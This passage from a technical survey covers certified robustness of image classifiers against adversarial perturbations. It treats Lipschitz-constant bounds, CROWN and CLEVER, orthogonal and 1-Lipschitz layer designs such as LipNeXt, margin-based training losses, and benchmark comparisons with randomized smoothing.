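Huang and colleagues applied their local bound to a network that another method had trained with a global bound, and its certified robust accuracy rose only slightly, from 51.3% to 51.8%. Certified accuracy reached 54.3% when they also used the local bound during training, so that the network could adapt to it.

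### Bounding the score instead of the slope

Even an exact local constant leaves a gap between the margin divided by the slope and the true distance. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $-0.4$ at the centre of the ball, and a disturbance can change this input by up to 0.5. The neuron switches on only near the edge of the ball, so its output rises from 0 to at most 0.1. Its local constant on this range is 1, so the Lipschitz bound on the rise is 0.5.

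CROWN, the method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids this error by bounding the scores directly. For an undecided ReLU that receives values between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it uses the straight line

$$\frac{u}{u - l}\,(y - l)$$

as an upper limit on the output for input $y$. This line rises from 0 at $y = l$ to $u$ at $y = u$. In the example, it never exceeds 0.1, which is exact. As a lower limit, CROWN uses either 0 or $y$, whichever lies closer to the ReLU over the range as a whole.

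Substituting these lines layer by layer produces a linear function of the input that lies below the winner's lead over a rival throughout the ball. A simple formula gives this function's smallest value on the ball. If that value is positive, the rival cannot win inside the ball. CROWN then searches for the largest radius that passes this test.

The CROWN paper compares it with certificates from Fast-Lip's local Lipschitz bounds on the same networks and images. Each figure is the average $\ell_2$ radius over 100 images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image:

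| Network | Fast-Lip | CROWN | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.065 | 0.228 | 2.0 s and 3.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.004 | 0.075 | 18.7 s and 21.8 s |

CROWN's radius is 3.5 times as large as Fast-Lip's on the first network and about 18 times as large on the second, with little extra computation on the deeper one. Part of the difference arises because Fast-Lip's local constants are too large, so the comparison does not show how much comes from relying on slopes. It does suggest that a Lipschitz constant is often the wrong tool for checking one input at a time, although a single global constant has the advantage of applying to every input.

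### Estimating the constant from samples

None of these methods is both fast and tight on the largest image classifiers, so some researchers estimate the local constant instead of proving a bound. The best-known estimate is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It needs only gradients, and they ran it on large ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3.

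CLEVER starts from Hein and Andriushchenko's local pairwise certificate, which requires the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two classes' scores. CLEVER estimates that constant by sampling random points in the ball around the input and computing the norm of the difference's gradient at each. The largest sampled norm is usually below the true maximum.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a way to correct for this. Suppose the gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 10. The largest of nine samples would then be 9 on average, and someone who knew the spread was even could work out the upper limit of 10 from that average. The real spread is unknown, but according to the theory, the maxima of large batches tend to follow one of a few families of distributions. CLEVER draws many batches, records the largest norm in each, and fits the family that has a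 finite upper limit to these maxima. It uses the fitted limit as the local constant.

There is no proof that this estimate is high enough, so a CLEVER score is not a certificate. Weng and colleagues present the score as an estimate of a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful disturbance, and report that it agrees well with the sizes of the disturbances that strong attacks find.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a network on which CLEVER fails. He added a staircase function to an ordinary, easily fooled network to round its input, for example to 255 steps per unit. Rounding barely changes the input, so the network remains about as easy to fool. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER gives the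 network a high robustness score.

CLEVER is only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction $p$ of each step, their slope is $1/p$, and a random point in one dimension lands on a ramp with probability $p$. With $p$ equal to one in a million, the staircase has a Lipschitz constant of a million, but 100,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of missing every ramp. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and no statistical correction helps. Making the ramps narrower increases the true constant and makes it harder to detect.

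The problem can also arise by accident. A sigmoid neuron that receives very large values may have a slope so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Goodfellow's main practical worry is that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

Weng and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that CLEVER samples many points around the input and uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. For layers with no useful gradient, such as the staircase, they adopt Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique from research on attacks. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the layer with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. They demonstrate this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier.

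The substitute solves the problem only if the user knows about the staircase and which layer to replace, so the objection about silent failures still stands. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates once the user finds and removes the cause of the missing gradients. An attack that succeeds with a disturbance smaller than the score shows that the score is inflated, but a failed attack does not show that the score is right.

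## How can a network be trained so that its constant is known and its bound tight?

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant after training is slow, loose or both, mainly because ordinary training ignores the constant. The alternative is to fix it before training. If every layer has constant 1, the composition rule makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz, so there is no need to compute a bound afterwards. Multiplying the output by a positive number L changes the constant to L.

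A bound of 1 can still be loose. Suppose that one layer halves the second coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and the next layer halves the first. Each layer has constant 1, but together they halve every vector, so ten such pairs shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. The certificate still divides the margin by 1, although the scores change by only about a thousandth as much as the input.

Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so they have no most-stretched direction that could fail to line up with the next layer's. Their products are also orthogonal, so multiplying the layers' norms gives the exact norm of the product, 1, at any depth. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, prove that networks with weight norms of at most 1 can be restricted in this way and still compute the same functions among those that give the best certificates,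 whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. If such a network computes one of these functions, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing any output.

### Why ReLU is a poor fit

The activations between the matrices can spoil this. The absolute value has smallest constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) .$$

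The weight matrices are the column $(1, -1)^\top$ and the row $(1, 1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the absolute value if its vectors of incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $u$ both have length at most 1. The network's slope at $x$ is the sum of $u_k w_k over the neurons that are on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can reach $1$ only if $u = w$ and $-1$ only if $u = -w$. The absolute value needs both slopes, and no choice of weights meets both conditions. The steepest symmetric V the network can produce has slopes of $\pm\tfrac12$.

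Anil and colleagues credit Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) with the general result that ReLU networks with constrained weight norms cannot even approximate $|x|$. In the same paper, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster and colleagues also showed that classifiers with strong Lipschitz-based guarantees exist, and they attributed the limitations to the methods then used to compute the constant.

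Anil and colleagues extended the negative result to every nondecreasing 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each coordinate separately, including sigmoid and tanh. A network with such an activation is linear if its weight norms are at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. For ReLU, this is because no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards. For its length to stay at 1, every neuron that affects the output has to be on at almost every input, which makes the network linear. As Anil and colleagues tightened the constraint in training, more neurons stayed on and the networks became closer to linear.

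Their answer was an activation called GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and turns $(a, b)$ into $(\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. MaxMin computes the absolute value without waste:

$$x \;\mapsto\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x, -x) \;\mapsto\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|, -|x|) \;\mapsto\; \tfrac12|x| + \tfrac12|x| = |x| .$$

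Both weight matrices now have norm 1, so the product bound is 1.

MaxMin is equivalent to rotating a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back, because the larger number is $\tfrac12(a + b + |a - b|)$ and the smaller is $\tfrac12(a + b - |a - b|)$.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and does not carry over directly to the $\ell_2$ norm, which most certificates use. They add that all such results so far cover only functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one score per class.

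A network may be able to represent a function and still have trouble learning it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to find fitting the training data harder than generalizing to new data, the reverse of the usual worry about large networks. It proposes replacing MaxMin with a zigzag function whose slopes are 1, $-1$ and 1, like the strokes of the letter N.

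### Penalties and normalization

The simplest way to get nearly orthogonal weights is to penalize departures from orthogonality. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the term

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

to the training loss for each weight matrix, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. With $\beta = \tfrac12$ and a step size of $\tfrac12$, one gradient step on this term alone replaces $W$ by

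$$W\big(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\big) ,$$

which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues note that this is exactly an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

In training, however, the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weight matrices end up close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal. Twenty layers with norm 1.05 have a product bound of 2.65, so a certificate requires computing the actual norms. Anil and colleagues avoid this competition by running the Björck–Bowie steps inside the network, so that each layer applies the corrected matrix. They find two or three steps per pass enough during training, and run 15 or more at the end to make the constraint tight.

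Spectral normalization, from a 2018 paper by Miyato and colleagues, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. It requires little computation, but it controls only the largest singular value. For example, dividing the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 5 by its norm leaves 0.6 and 1. Ten such layers shrink the first coordinate to 0.6% of its size, although the constraint would allow it to keep its full size.

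### Weights that satisfy the constraint by construction

Most current methods let the optimizer adjust an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and use a fixed formula to turn $\theta$ into the weight matrix $W$. Whatever values $\theta$ takes, $W$ has norm at most 1. In this table, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix defined below.

| Method | Weight matrix $W$ | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
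| Skew-symmetric exponential | $\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac16 A^3 + \dots$ | All 1 |
| Cayley transform | $(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ | All 1 |
| Block reflector (BRO) | $I - 2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | All 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | At most 1 |

The first two formulas work because $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is therefore $\exp(-A)$, which is its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. For the Cayley transform, $(I + A)^\top = I - A$, and these matrices commute, so

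$$W^\top W = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A)(I - A)(I + A)^{-1} = I .$$

For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 53 degrees. Neither formula can produce a mirror reflection.

BRO produces only reflections, each of which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of $\theta$ and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. The matrix $\theta$ must have fewer columns than rows, since a square invertible $\theta$ would always give $-I$.

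AOL gives up exact orthogonality for a much simpler computation. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, divide each column of $\theta$ by the square root of

$$D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(\theta^\top \theta)_{ij}\big| .$$

In the matrix $D - \theta^\top\theta$, each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so

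$$\|\theta D^{-1/2}x\|^2 = x^\top D^{-1/2}\,\theta^\top\theta\, D^{-1/2}x \;\le\; x^\top x .$$

If the columns of $\theta$ are already perpendicular, $D$ contains their squared lengths, and AOL rescales each column to length 1. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 5 becomes the identity, whereas spectral normalization gives it entries 0.6 and 1. For columns that are far from perpendicular, AOL can shrink the singular values as much as spectral normalization does. The matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ has $D_{11} = D_{22} = 45$, so AOL divides the matrix by $\sqrt{45}$, its spectral norm, which leaves singular values of 1 and 1/3. Prach and Lampert found that training moves the weights close to orthogonal.

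Convolutions are harder because the constraint applies to the layer's full matrix, while training adjusts only a small kernel. One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with $c$ channels into a separate $c \times c$ matrix for each frequency if the image wraps around at its edges. One can then apply the Cayley or BRO formula to each matrix, but the layer has to transform its input and transform the result back. Li and colleagues had earlier built orthogonal kernels by composing very small ones. A third design, skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), computes the exponential series with repeated convolutions instead of repeated matrix multiplications.

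### Layers with the activation inside

Another group of designs constrains the linear part and the activation together. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), computes

$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta\,\rho(\theta^\top x + b) ,$$

where $\rho$ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The rule for residual blocks would give this layer a constant of 3, since the identity contributes 1 and the second term up to 2. Its true constant never exceeds 1.

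The proof uses the same slope inequality as LipSDP, the semidefinite-programming method for bounding a finished network. Let the input change by $\Delta x$ and the activation's outputs by $\Delta z$, and write $s = \|\theta\|_2$. The activation's inputs change by $\theta^\top \Delta x$, so the slope inequality, added up over all neurons, gives $\Delta z^\top \theta^\top \Delta x \ge \|\Delta z\|^2$. Therefore

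$$\begin{aligned}
\|\Delta f\|^2 &= \|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac{4}{s^2}\,\Delta z^\top\theta^\top\Delta x + \frac{4}{s^4}\,\|\theta\,\Delta z\|^2 \\
&\le \|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac{4}{s^2}\,\|\Delta z\|^2 + \frac{4}{s^2}\,\|\Delta z\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

With one input, $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the ReLU version of the layer is $x - 2\max(0, x) = -|x|$, so a single CPL layer can represent the function that ordinary ReLU layers could not. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves more generally that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed region. The limitation that Huster and colleagues found therefore comes from combining ReLU with separately constrained weight matrices, and changing either the activation or the layer removes it.

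SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the single number $\|\theta\|_2^2$ with a diagonal matrix:

$$f(x) = x - 2\,\theta D^{-1}\rho(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i} ,$$

where training also adjusts the positive numbers $q_i$. The same proof works for any diagonal $D$ for which $D - \theta^\top\theta$ has no negative eigenvalues. Choosing $D = \|\theta\|_2^2 I$ gives CPL, and setting every $q_i$ to 1 gives the $D$ of AOL.

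The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, has no residual term. It computes

$$f(x) = \sqrt2\,A^\top \Psi\,\rho\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix and a Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$. The earlier example $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$, for which the product bound is 2 and LipSDP's bound is 1, has exactly this form, with $B = (1, 1)^\top/\sqrt2$, $A = (1, -1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $\Psi = I$. Sandwich layers thus let the optimizer search among networks that LipSDP would certify, without solving a semidefinite program.

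SLL has only one hidden layer in each residual block. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) allows several layers by factorizing the semidefinite condition for the whole block, and reports accuracy gains of 3–13% over SLL on 121 small tabular data sets.

### Updates that stay orthogonal

The formulas above run in every training step, and the optimizer has to differentiate through them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, remove them by keeping the weight matrix orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to $W$, and the sum is generally not orthogonal. They multiply $W$ by a small rotation instead. In its basic form, with gradient $G$ and step size $\eta$, the update is

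$$W \leftarrow W \exp(-\eta S), \qquad S = \tfrac12\big(W^\top G - G^\top W\big) .$$

Since $S$ is skew-symmetric, its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product.

Computing the full matrix exponential for every layer at every step would take too long, but each update is small, so Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of the exponential's power series. If the update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, they stop after the squared term, which leaves an error of about $0.05^3/6$, or 0.00002. For larger updates, they include one or two more terms. These errors accumulate, so once per epoch (one pass through the training data) they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. SOC applies the same series to the whole parameter matrix, which is not small, so it needs more terms.

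This update works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, and Brau and colleagues know of no version that works for kernels. LipNeXt therefore contains no convolutions. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

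For a single row of pixels, the columns of the convolution's matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and they must be perpendicular if the matrix is orthogonal. If the kernel had two or more nonzero entries, a copy could be shifted until only its first nonzero entry overlapped the last one of the original, and their inner product would not be zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero entry. This argument needs a kernel no wider than about half the image, a condition missing from the published theorem. On a row of four pixels, the kernel $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ also preserves length, even though all four of its entries are nonzero.

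Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some channels by one pixel, and multiplies by $R^\top$ and then by another orthogonal matrix. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the other three quarters do not move. The shift is the only step that passes information between neighbouring pixels, and removing it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, perhaps because this discards information about position. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

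### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss may have certificates that are valid but tiny. At constant 1, certifying a radius of $36/255$ takes a margin of $\sqrt2 \times 36/255 \approx 0.2$. The hinge loss asks for exactly this much:

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M(x)\big) ,$$

where $M(x)$ is the margin measured from the true class. The loss is zero once the image is correct and certified.

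Prach and Lampert use a smoother loss with two settings. They subtract an offset $m$ from the true class's score, divide all scores by a temperature $t$, and apply the usual softmax and cross-entropy. With two classes and margin $M$, the loss is

$$t \log\big(1 + e^{(m - M)/t}\big) ,$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ shrinks.

The settings $t$ and $m$ determine which images training concentrates on. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margins of two images of different classes at distance 2 can add up to at most $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$, so increasing one image's margin may reduce another's. An image with margin 1.4 has seven times the margin it needs to be certified at radius $36/255$. With the ordinary loss, $t = 1$ and $m = 0$, the gradient of its loss with respect to the scores is still 40% as large as for an image on the decision boundary. With $t = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, that gradient is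 almost zero. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy.

Later losses refine the allocation. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to each image's closest rival class. The logit-annealing loss introduced with BRO gives less weight to images whose margin is already large. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* trains directly on a smooth version of the certified radius, with a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes.

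### Tightening the product bound by optimizing it

GloRo, the training method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, leaves the layers unconstrained and computes the ordinary product bound at every training step. It uses the bound to score an extra class that means "cannot certify". The training loss is the cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one. If an image is classified correctly but not certified, the extra class has the highest score and the loss is high. The optimizer can reduce the loss by widening the gap between scores or by lowering the bound.

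Leino and colleagues found that the bound became tight during GloRo training. Kuang and colleagues explain that changes such as rescaling the neurons can lower the product bound without changing any prediction. Lowering the bound also lowers the score of the extra class, so gradient descent favors such changes. The extremely loose product bounds in the literature come from networks that were not trained to keep the bound small.

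Kuang and colleagues took this further in 2026 and challenged the assumption that certified training needs special layers. They penalize the plain product bound and replace ReLU with an activation that returns both the cosine and the sine of each input. The two slopes are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, whose squares add up to 1, so small changes keep their length and no neuron can go dead. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

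$$w\sin(x + b) = (w\sin b)\cos x + (w\cos b)\sin x .$$

This removes a cause of looseness that LipSDP cannot detect. The terms $\sin x$ and $\sin(x + \pi)$ cancel, but a method that ignores biases bounds the Lipschitz constant of their sum by 2. In the new form, both weights are zero, so the bound is also zero.

One training method minimizes the loss plus $\mu$ times the product bound. Every 200 steps it multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so $\mu$ increases whenever the bound is too high. One network trained this way missed its target by 0.23%, but its certificate is still valid if it uses the network's actual bound rather than the target.

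The method was compared with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL on MNIST digits, using small networks and ten target constants from 10 to 100. The penalized cosine-and-sine network had the lowest training loss at the seven largest constants, and CPL at the three smallest. A ReLU network with the same penalty also beat all four special designs at the three largest constants, but at 10 its loss was about eleven times CPL's. This fits the analysis of $|x|$, since ReLU's waste matters most when the constraint is tight.

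Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every constant, so the differences in training loss hardly affected predictions on new images. They may not affect certificates much either. At a constant of 100, Sandwich's loss was 2.5 times the new method's. For a confidently classified image with margin $M$, the cross-entropy is roughly $e^{-M}$, so reducing the loss by that factor adds about 0.9 to the margin and 0.006 to the certified radius. Kuang and colleagues left MaxMin networks out of this test because they took too long to run.

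The second experiment supports the method more strongly. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, constrained to a Lipschitz constant of 1 in a learned norm. The cosine-and-sine network's training error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best possible linear compression. None of the other seven networks, including one with MaxMin, did noticeably better than the linear method.

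### What training and inference cost

Computing $W$ from $\theta$ adds work to every training step. After training, one can usually compute $W$ once and store it, and the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues list two exceptions: Fourier-based layers, which need a transform and an inverse transform for every input, and the original SOC layer, which recomputes its series for every input. They do not rank the designs, since the best choice depends on memory, available compute and target radius, and refer readers to a 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues of memory use, speed and certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite its finding that residual designs such as CPL and SLL perform better.

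Much of the overhead comes from the implementation. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) present a software library whose standard orthogonal convolution builds an explicit kernel and passes it to the ordinary convolution routine. On ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, each training step takes at most 1.13 times as long as with unconstrained convolutions, and they put the typical slowdown at about 10%. They note, however, that certified training usually needs more steps to converge. Their version of SOC computes the exponential once per update instead of once per input. It also stores one intermediate result instead of one per term of the series, which leaves memory for larger networks and batches.

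LipNeXt saves time in another way, by using only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet, a BRO network, uses Fourier transforms, which require complex numbers that mainstream software handles only at higher precision. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5.

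A constraint that holds by construction depends on correct code. While testing their library, Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation called HouseHolder was missing a factor of $1/\sqrt2$, so its constant was $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. Ten such activations could raise a network's constant to 32, while its certificates would still be based on a constant of 1.

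## How accurate are certified networks, and must the guarantee cost accuracy?

The best Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 classifies 85.0% of the test images correctly. For 73.2% of the test images, the answer is correct and provably cannot be changed by any $\ell_2$ disturbance up to $36/255$. With extra computer-generated training images, the two figures rise to 92.7% and 81.7%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they are 57.0% and 41.2%. All these results come from versions of LipNeXt, the 2026 design that replaces convolutions with shifts.

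### Results on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier designs. All figures are percentages of the test images, and the last three columns give CRA at the stated radius.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
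| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, CRA at $36/255$ rose by almost 12 points in five years. The ranking changes at $108/255$, where AOL certifies 49.0% of the images and the larger LipNeXt only 43.3%, although AOL's ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower. At that radius, AOL certifies about two thirds of the images it classifies correctly, and LipNeXt about half. The two networks have a similar amount of margin but distribute it differently across images, so a single CRA figure is not very informative without the accuracy and the CRA at other radii.

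The newer layers account for less of the improvement since 2021 than the table suggests, and most of it came from network size, training recipe and data. Hu and colleagues also list results for older layers in larger, more modern networks trained with generated images. In these networks, the Cayley layer reaches 77.7% at $36/255$, compared with 61.4% in 2021. BRO layers reach 78.3%, and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 79.2%.

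The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. These extra images matter because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without extra data, its ordinary accuracy kept rising but its CRA fell. The table shows the start of this decline at the two larger radii, where the 256-million-parameter version has a lower CRA than the 64-million-parameter one.

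### Results on ImageNet

Poor results on ImageNet have long been the main criticism of Lipschitz certificates. LipNeXt with two billion parameters improves on those results, but the size of the improvement depends on the radius. At $36/255$, it certifies 41.2% of the images, only half a point more than a BRONet with 86 million parameters trained with generated images. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, the previous best in the comparison.

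Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, because certifying a radius of 1 requires much larger margins than certifying $36/255$. The network trained for radius 1 reaches 22.4% CRA at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy is 41.0%, 16 points below the 57.0% of the network trained for $36/255$.

### Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz argument

Randomized smoothing is the main competitor to Lipschitz-based certification for $\ell_2$ certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) names these two approaches as the current best for this norm. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that both rest on the same principle.

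Smoothing can be applied to any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and runs an ordinary network on each one. The output is the class the network predicts most often. Smoothing doesn't require knowing the network's own Lipschitz constant, which may be very large.

Let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets class $A$. Suppose first that a flat boundary separates class $A$ from everything else, and that $x$ lies on $A$'s side at distance $s$ from it. A noisy copy stays on that side with probability $\Phi(s/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Undoing $\Phi$ gives

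$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x)) = \frac{s}{\sigma} ,$$

which changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

No other boundary can make this quantity change faster. Moving $x$ in a direction $u$ of length 1 changes $p_A$ at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{the copy } x + \sigma z \text{ gets class } A]\;\, u^\top z\big] ,$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise. This average is largest if the copies that get class $A$ are exactly those with the largest values of $u^\top z$, which is the case of a flat boundary. The rate is then $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve, the derivative of $\Phi$. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p_A$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$, so by the chain rule the two factors cancel and leave $1/\sigma$.

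The transformed vote shares are thus scores with a known Lipschitz constant each. A constant that bounds each score separately brings a factor of 2 into the certificate, so the certified radius is

$$r(x) = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2/\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big) ,$$

where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues had proved this formula earlier in 2019 with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests.

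*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses the Lipschitz proof to let the noise level vary between inputs, which proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma hardly allow. The noise level only has to be constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier chooses the level and certifies that it is constant there.

### What smoothing gains and what it costs

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than any Lipschitz network. Sun and colleagues tested a design by Carlini and colleagues in which a diffusion model removes the noise and a large pretrained classifier labels the result. The table gives percentages, with the smoothed figures taken from Sun and colleagues and the last row from Hu and colleagues.

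| Classifier | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma = 1$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Smoothed, $\sigma$ chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0 | | 22.4 | | |

At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. Part of the advantage comes from ready-made networks, since smoothing works with any classifier, while a Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and training. But that cannot explain all of it. In 2019, Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard network of about 25 million parameters, on images perturbed by an attack on the smoothed classifier. With smoothing, they certified 28% of ImageNet images at radius 2, more than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt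 certifies at radius 1.

The two literatures report CIFAR-10 results at different radii, but the results can still be compared because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. Without extra data, the best smoothed network of Salman and colleagues certified 58% of the images at radius 0.5. The larger LipNeXt certifies 43.3% at $108/255$, or about 0.42, so it must be at least 14 points behind at 0.5. When both use extra data, smoothing certifies 63% at 0.5 and LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. The smoothed figures are the best result at each radius, possibly from different networks, and Hu and colleagues point out that tests of smoothed networks usually cover no more than 1,000 images.

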